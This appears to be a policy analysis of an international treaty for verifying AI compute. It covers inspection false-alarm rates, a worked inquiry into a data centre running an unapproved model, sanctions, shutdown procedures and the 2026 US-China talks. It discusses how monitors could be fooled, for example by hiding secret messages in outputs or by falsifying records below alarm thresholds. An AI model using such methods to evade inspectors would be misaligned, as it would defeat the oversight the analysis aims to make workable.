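Under another proposal, middle powers would make their own agreement without waiting for the superpowers. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware to countries outside a verification system and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If a country continued dangerous AI development, the members would move together from export controls to sanctions and eventually a full embargo. In an extreme case, they could claim a right of self-defence.

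The population threshold is harder to reach than the GDP one. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its people. To reach the population threshold, they would need to recruit India, or several large countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

The coalition's leverage would depend mainly on whether it included the Netherlands, with ASML's lithography machines, and South Korea, with its memory-chip makers. Few exporters of nuclear technology have been in such a strong position. Belfield notes that each dual-use product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

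An embargo would restrict the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running. Five US companies own more than 14 million H100-equivalents. If those chips could all work together, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five hours. The coalition could therefore slow a years-long race but not prevent a dangerous run next month. The United States could also retaliate, and several likely members depend on it for their defence.

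Forethought, a research group, recommends almost the opposite strategy. It thinks US companies will probably develop superintelligence, and advises allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to support the United States and use its need for their help against China as leverage. That might win them a share of the benefits, but it would not slow the race.

### Why a member makes a poor host

A country that had joined an embargo against China, or had followed Forethought's advice, could hardly ask China for the weights of its best models.

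Hosting would be awkward even under a treaty that both great powers had signed. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. A state that wanted to run a neutral data centre would therefore probably have to join. As a party, it would have to:

- assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against states outside the treaty;
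- offer asylum to whistleblowers, including employees of its own guests;
- refrain from reprisals if one state attacked another's AI facilities in accordance with the treaty.

Switzerland would find the last of these especially difficult. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the two countries could be at war under international law, whatever the treaty called the attack. Swiss neutrality would then limit what either side could do on Swiss territory.

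Scher and colleagues also mention the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where it could be confiscated or destroyed if its owner left the treaty. A host that confiscated a great power's chips would be enforcing the treaty. To spare the host from deciding whether to act, the treaty could specify exactly when hardware locks would disable the chips, and the host would only have to not tamper with the locks. A neutral state could also accept the limits on training but stay out of votes on violations and penalties. The draft treaty has no such form of membership, so one would have to be added.

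### Ten false alarms a day

Whoever runs the regime will mostly deal with accidental faults. Suppose inspectors carry out 3,000 checks a day at each of 335 large data centres, the lower estimate given earlier, for a total of about one million checks a day. If one honest record in 100,000 fails by accident, inspectors will see about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. The failure rate is an assumption, since no complete system exists to measure.

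Even if a check passes 99.999% of honest records, a single alarm would be very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the sites is cheating, and that 0.1% of a cheating site's records are false. If a site is cheating, the checks there would catch an average of three false records a day. Given the 1% chance of cheating, inspectors should expect an average of 0.03 real alarms a day alongside the ten false ones, so only about 0.3% of alarms would be real.

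An honest site would have an alarm about every 33 days, while the cheating site would have three a day. The authority could therefore wait for several alarms at the same site before starting a formal inquiry.

| Alarms at one site in a day that trigger an inquiry | Mistaken inquiries worldwide | Chance of catching the cheating site on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3,600 a year | 95% |
| 2 | About 54 a year | 81% |
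| 3 | About one every two years | 58% |

With a threshold of three, the authority would miss the cheat on many days but would catch it within a week more than 99% of the time. That trade-off is worthwhile because diplomats could not handle ten accusations a day.

A more patient cheat could exploit the threshold by falsifying only 0.01% of a site's records. Three alarms would then fall on the same day only about once every seven months. At a site with 200,000 chips, this would hide the work of 20 chips, which would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But a state that did the same at 100 sites would have the equivalent of 2,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks if it could combine their work. The authority should therefore also count alarms by country. The 100 sites would normally produce three false alarms a day in total, and the cheating would raise that to about 33.

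The calculation assumes that accidental faults occur independently, but one bad software update could set off hundreds of alarms in an hour. A state that planned to cheat might also use badly maintained machines while the parties were measuring the normal fault rate, to make faults seem common. Neutral laboratories could repeat the measurement on their own machines.

### From a failed check to a finding

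Suppose three checks fail in one day at a Chinese data centre with 200,000 chips. China has declared that the site runs only approved models. Each time, repeating the computation gives a different answer from the recorded one. The illustrative procedure below combines Cankaya's idea of gradual disclosure with the deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The American, Chinese and neutral checking computers first repeat the work. If only one set gave a different answer, that set would probably be faulty. Here all three get the same answer, which differs from the record, so the cause of the mismatch lies in the data centre or its declaration. The operator isolates the three servers that did the original work, and inspectors seal them without switching them off or wiping them.

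At this stage, faults and cheating can look the same.

| What the experts see | Innocent cause | Form of cheating | Test that could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional wrong answers from a few servers | Failing memory | Secret messages hidden in the answers | Examine the servers in a laboratory |
| Wrong answers from many servers, all starting in the same hour | A software update that nobody logged | A switch to a different model | Repeat the work with the software the operator names |
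| Data that does not match its hash | A damaged disk | Altered or deleted records | Ask for a backup copy |
| More power use than the declared work explains | A badly calibrated meter | Undeclared training | Run a known job on the same servers |

The United States then notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The operator says that engineers installed new software and forgot to log it. This is easy to test because the operator can supply the software and the checking computers can run the three jobs again. If all three long answers now match word for word, the explanation is almost certainly true.

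In five days, the chips at a site of this size could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35 times the draft's limit for a single run. The network taps must therefore keep recording throughout the inquiry, and inspectors should check more records than usual.

In this case the answers still don't match. The experts ask for the three servers' maintenance logs and a month of their records. This material goes only to the neutral experts and the isolated computers. If the American government could see it after every failed check, it would have a reason to make checks fail. The computers repeat another 3,000 jobs from these servers and find 60 more mismatches. The normal fault rate would probably produce none. Failing memory could still explain the result, so somebody has to examine the hardware.

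China agrees to a visit, and a team of American, Chinese and neutral inspectors enters the site within 24 hours. The inspectors check the seals, interview the engineers and take the servers to a laboratory that both governments accept. The laboratory finds that the servers' memory works. If it had been faulty, the operator would have replaced it and the inquiry would have ended. The servers' disks contain a model not on the approved list, and when the laboratory runs it, the model reproduces all 63 answers exactly.

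The neutral experts can now report that the servers ran an unapproved model and that the declaration was false, but they cannot tell from the machines who was responsible. An engineer may have tried a new model without permission, the company may have wanted an advantage over its competitors, or the government may have ordered it. The treaty can avoid part of this problem by making each state responsible for violations at its declared sites, whoever commits them.

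The experts can also say how much computing was involved. Three servers with eight chips each would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If nothing larger turns up, a proportionate response would be to delete the model and check ten times as many records at the site for the next six months.

The evidence would often be less clear, for instance because a server had failed completely before anyone could examine it. The experts should then be free to report that the mismatch remains unexplained, which would justify extra checks but not sanctions.

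### What happens to a state that cheats?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcement to taxation. An employer withholds tax before paying wages, and the tax office recovers any shortfall later. Similarly, a chip that needs a licence can prevent a forbidden run, while fines and seizures come afterwards. Prevention matters more in a treaty between great powers, because no outside body can force the United States or China to pay a fine or surrender chips.

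Suspending chip deliveries is the mildest of the serious penalties, and the parties can easily reverse it. If a country's stock of chips would otherwise double every year through imports, a six-month suspension would leave it with about 29% fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. That would hurt a country that imports all its chips much more than one with its own chip factories, such as China. A suspension would not stop either country from misusing the chips it already had.

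Disabling the chips a state keeps on neutral territory would work faster, but the state would then have less reason to stay in the treaty.

Economic sanctions can do more damage, but the United States and China can each veto them at the UN. If either did, other governments would have to impose them individually and bear the cost. Scher and colleagues list trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans among the steps that should normally come before any use of force.

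A mistaken attack would be far worse than a mistaken trade restriction. If the authority treated every alarm as a case and mistook a fault for cheating in only one case in 1,000, it would still make three or four false findings a year. No government should use force over failed computations without independent evidence, such as undeclared chips that inspectors have seen in person.

Withdrawal is the hardest case. Under the draft, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that intended to race ahead in AI development would probably expel the inspectors and keep its chips.

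Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Such a switch would work within minutes, but a hacker or a false finding could destroy much of a country's computing power. Licences that expire every week would be slower but safer, since the parties could renew them after a mistake.

Destroying the chips and closing the factories would give the other parties far more time to react, because a state that left the regime might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. However, this means a large state could complete a forbidden run within days of expelling the inspectors, so the other parties would have to agree on their response in advance.

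## Would the United States and China accept it?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed on any limit that inspectors could check. President Trump had promised "joint guardrails" with China without explaining what they would be.

### The companies and the White House

American AI companies have moved further than their government. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo, which builds such tools and so stands to benefit, cites the letter as a reason to speed up work on verification. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for pacing in an essay, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work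 inside their companies.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Reuters, they are to hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By the same date, each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

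China gains nothing directly from these promises, because the auditors work for American companies and report to Americans. But a company that is used to outside auditors would probably find treaty inspectors easier to accept.

Trump's position has shifted. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 20 November he announced that he and President Xi Jinping were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has said what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them.

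The last two statements are compatible if Trump objects to an international regulator but not to a deal between two presidents. He would then accept a bilateral arrangement more readily than a new agency. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became policy, American companies could not build a large shared site in a neutral country, though the policy might not cover a few server racks owned by the governments.

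The US government also wants to stay ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said attackers were using these models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

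### What Beijing has said

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xiong's Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A treaty on compute would fit that aim, but the report does not mention limits, inspections or a third country.

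Three days earlier, a journalist had asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the US-led declaration on AI supply chains, which Singapore signed but Switzerland did not. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). She did not name Singapore, but the group of signatories it joined sounds like one of those circles.

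China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the November chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing might therefore ask for looser export controls in return for inspections, but Washington is tightening them.

China may also resist limits that leave it permanently behind. A Global Times article on Trump's press conference raises this objection to nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, saying that China's arsenal is too small for the talks to be fair. The gap in compute is also large. Five US companies own more than 14 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about 2 million.

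The choice of rule would affect that imbalance. If each side could use only 20% of its chips to make AI more capable, as in Dean and Larsen's example, the American companies would have 2.8 million chips for this and China would have 400,000, so the American lead would remain seven to one. A cap on the size of each training run would give both sides the same maximum, although the Americans could carry out more runs. China therefore has reason to prefer a cap, and the United States has reason to prefer a limit on the share of chips used.

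### The talks so far

| Date in 2026 | Event | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Nothing signed |
| September | First AI dialogue, in the United States | Exchange of views on risks |
| Late September | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Agreement to create a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Verbal understandings on military AI and "joint guardrails" |
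| 27 November | Date set for the second AI dialogue | Unconfirmed |
| 14–15 December | Trump and Xi due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | |

The May AI talks between Trump and Xi produced nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue. It took place within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*), while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House then said the two sides would meet again by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

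United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had agreed to meet on 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day, or where. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Its account of his plans does not mention compute verification or a third country either. In a November article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such duties would eventually raise the question of who checks that developers meet them.

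The incident channel is the most concrete result. The two governments agreed in September to set it up and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But by mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

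The understanding on military AI is weaker. Bessent says the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese account named no limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Biden made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Both promises suggest that the leaders see a common danger, but they are poor evidence that either country would admit inspectors.

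### Why they might still refuse

**Military computing.** Neither military would let the other see what its AI systems do, but exempting all military chips would ruin the treaty. If the United States exempted 1% of the 14 million H100-equivalents mentioned above, those 140,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. For such a run to take at least a year, each side would have to keep its exempt stock below about 8,000 chips.

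One compromise would be to count military chips without checking their workloads. The armed forces might want far more than 8,000 chips, since they use AI to analyse drone images and intelligence. Those jobs mostly involve running trained models, which small, separate groups of chips can do. A treaty could therefore allow more military chips if inspectors could confirm that nobody had joined them into a training cluster. Harack and colleagues' sealed containers would be one speculative way to check this.

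Both governments have reason to fear that inspectors would spy on them. The scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive has made this fear more prominent in Washington, although Bessent says the allegations did not come up when Trump met Xi. Showing inspectors hashes and verdicts instead of models would address much of the concern, but not the fear that a registry of data centres could become a list of targets.

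On 20 November, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins." A leader who believes a lead in superintelligence would be decisive will expect the other side to cheat, and may cheat too despite a high chance of getting caught.

The best reply is that an honest state could catch up. Suppose a cheat trains a forbidden model on 10,000 hidden chips. The run would take 290 days, but inspectors discover it after 90. A rival with a million monitored chips could then complete the same run in three days. Keeping the chips intact makes it easier for a state to break out of the treaty, but it also makes a small secret project less rewarding. This reply fails if nobody discovers the project until it has finished and the new system gives its owner a lasting advantage.

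It also assumes that leaders act on the evidence. A president who had staked his reputation on the agreement might explain away an ambiguous result. That is a good reason to publish the experts' findings of fact, even if governments keep control over penalties.

Negotiators could take years to write rules for a technology that changes every few months. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a cap set at the start of five years of talks would be more than 200 times too high by the end.

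Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on the measuring equipment first and the numbers last. They could also let a technical body adjust the numbers, as Scher and colleagues propose. Neither step helps much if the leaders do not want an agreement. A dialogue within the trade talks could also stop because of a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths, and the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

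Trump's phrase "the two of us" suggests no obvious role for Singapore or Switzerland, and he describes the United States and China as the only leading players. There is precedent for leaving out third parties, since American and Soviet inspectors inspected each other's sites under the missile treaties without neutral help. Two governments that only wanted to count chips could probably do the same.

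A third country becomes more useful when verification requires testing secret models, because neither the United States nor China would want the other to host the tests. The two governments might therefore begin verification without a third country and turn to a neutral laboratory when they need such tests. Neutral states that want to host them should have a laboratory working before then, because the two governments are unlikely to wait.

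### How soon could it work?

Estimates of readiness differ partly because they describe different tasks.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Not possible in 2025; possible after five years of serious effort | Rules on what data centres compute |
| Harack and colleagues | Months | Some devices that engineers add to existing servers |
| Cankaya | Weeks or months to install, as a goal | Taps and checking computers around existing chips |
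| Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board | From two years to never | Checks that work through the hardware |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | 98.5% of existing chips found, no date given here | Joint US-Chinese tracing of the chip supply |

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement than the five-year figure would suggest. They accept that many of the ideal tools do not exist, but argue that governments could often compensate by giving inspectors more access. A state that let inspectors live at its data centres and read its logs would need fewer of these tools. But it would also reveal more, so the governments that trust each other least would have to wait longest for an agreement.

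Plan A assumes that Washington and Beijing are already cooperating, so its 98.5% figure is an estimate of what two willing governments could find. It is little evidence of whether they would be willing. The figure is also for finding chips, while Harack and colleagues' five-year figure is for checking what the chips do. If most of the chips were switched off, a treaty might at first require only finding them.

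The five-year estimate assumes "serious effort", and work in 2026 is largely small pilots such as Amodo's rack and Lucid's two servers. If governments began that effort in 2027, they should not expect the full set of tools before about 2032. The optimists may be right that it would take less time, and pilots will be a better test of that than further surveys of experts.

### Switching the chips off

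If governments wanted a pause before the tools for checking workloads were ready, they could turn data centres off and watch that they stayed off. Inspectors would then not have to know what a chip was computing, because it should not be computing anything. The procedure might look like this:

1. The owner saves its data, removes the disks that hold models and customers' files, and shuts down the chips.
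2. Inspectors count the chips, test a random sample to make sure they are real, and seal the racks.
3. Engineers disconnect the main power supply and leave a small one for lights and cameras.
4. Meters, temperature sensors and cameras send readings to both governments, and inspectors return at random to check the seals.

Power meters would be far more useful at a site that has been shut down than at a working one, where a 10% error could hide thousands of chips. The closed site should draw almost nothing, so a meter that can detect an extra 0.1 megawatts would reveal 100 working chips. Those chips would need 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest threshold proposed for a ban. An owner might bring in a generator to avoid the meter, which is why the seals and temperature sensors matter.

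Neutral inspectors would suit this job because they would need less expertise than at a working data centre and, with the disks gone, would see few secrets. The work would resemble the IAEA's use of seals on stored nuclear material.

A full shutdown would be expensive. A million H100-equivalents cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, and their owners would also lose business. A partial shutdown would be cheaper but less effective. If a country with a million chips left 100,000 running to serve customers, those chips could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors would still need to check their workloads.

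A shutdown would also not affect hidden chips, and a large state could break the seals, restart and finish a forbidden run within days. Removing large power transformers would give the other side more warning, because transformers take a long time to replace.

Trump wants more data centres, so a general shutdown has little chance at present. But some American politicians favour steps towards one. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A severe accident might make her position more popular, and a government that had never practised a shutdown would then have to improvise one.

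### What could start without a treaty

George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expects the two governments to start with something relatively easy in order to build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He was talking about farm trade, but small technical projects could serve the same purpose for AI.

| First step | Who could start it | What success would show | What would remain unknown |
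|---|---|---|---|
| Name one claim to verify, such as "inference only" | The US-China dialogue | Which tools engineers should build first | Whether the tools work |
| Rehearse the incident channel | The two governments | That somebody answers, and how fast | Whether either would report a real accident |
| Test the same public model separately and compare results | American and Chinese evaluators | How far their methods agree | How to test a secret model |
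| Seal a hall of older chips for a month | One data centre owner | That outsiders can confirm a shutdown | Whether other chips are running elsewhere |
| Run a joint trial on a test rack in a third country | Universities and engineering firms | That both sides trust the same readings | Whether the system survives a hostile state, or works with 100,000 chips |

Amodo says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some verification tools work for only one claim. Participants in the dialogue could easily name those claims, since doing so would not commit anyone to a limit.

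The joint trial would teach engineers the most. It could be much smaller than the exchange of 1,000-chip sites suggested earlier, with 64 Nvidia chips and 64 Huawei chips in the same building. The Nvidia chips should be H200s, which China can already buy under licence, so its engineers would learn little that Washington has tried to keep from them. Amodo's pilot also uses H200s. At the H100's 2025 price, the 64 Nvidia chips would cost about $2 million.

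Each side would prepare 20 jobs on its own chips, using a public model such as Switzerland's Apertus. For each job, it would toss a coin to decide whether to hide training inside declared inference. The other side would then have to say which jobs hid training. Guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the other side could detect hidden training. A job of 10²⁰ FLOP takes 64 chips a little over an hour, so each side could finish its 20 in about a day.

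The trial would be simpler to hold in Switzerland, because companies do not need the new US licence to send chips there. A trial in Singapore would reveal more, because it would need the US government's permission, and it would be useful to learn of a refusal before anyone built a neutral data centre there.
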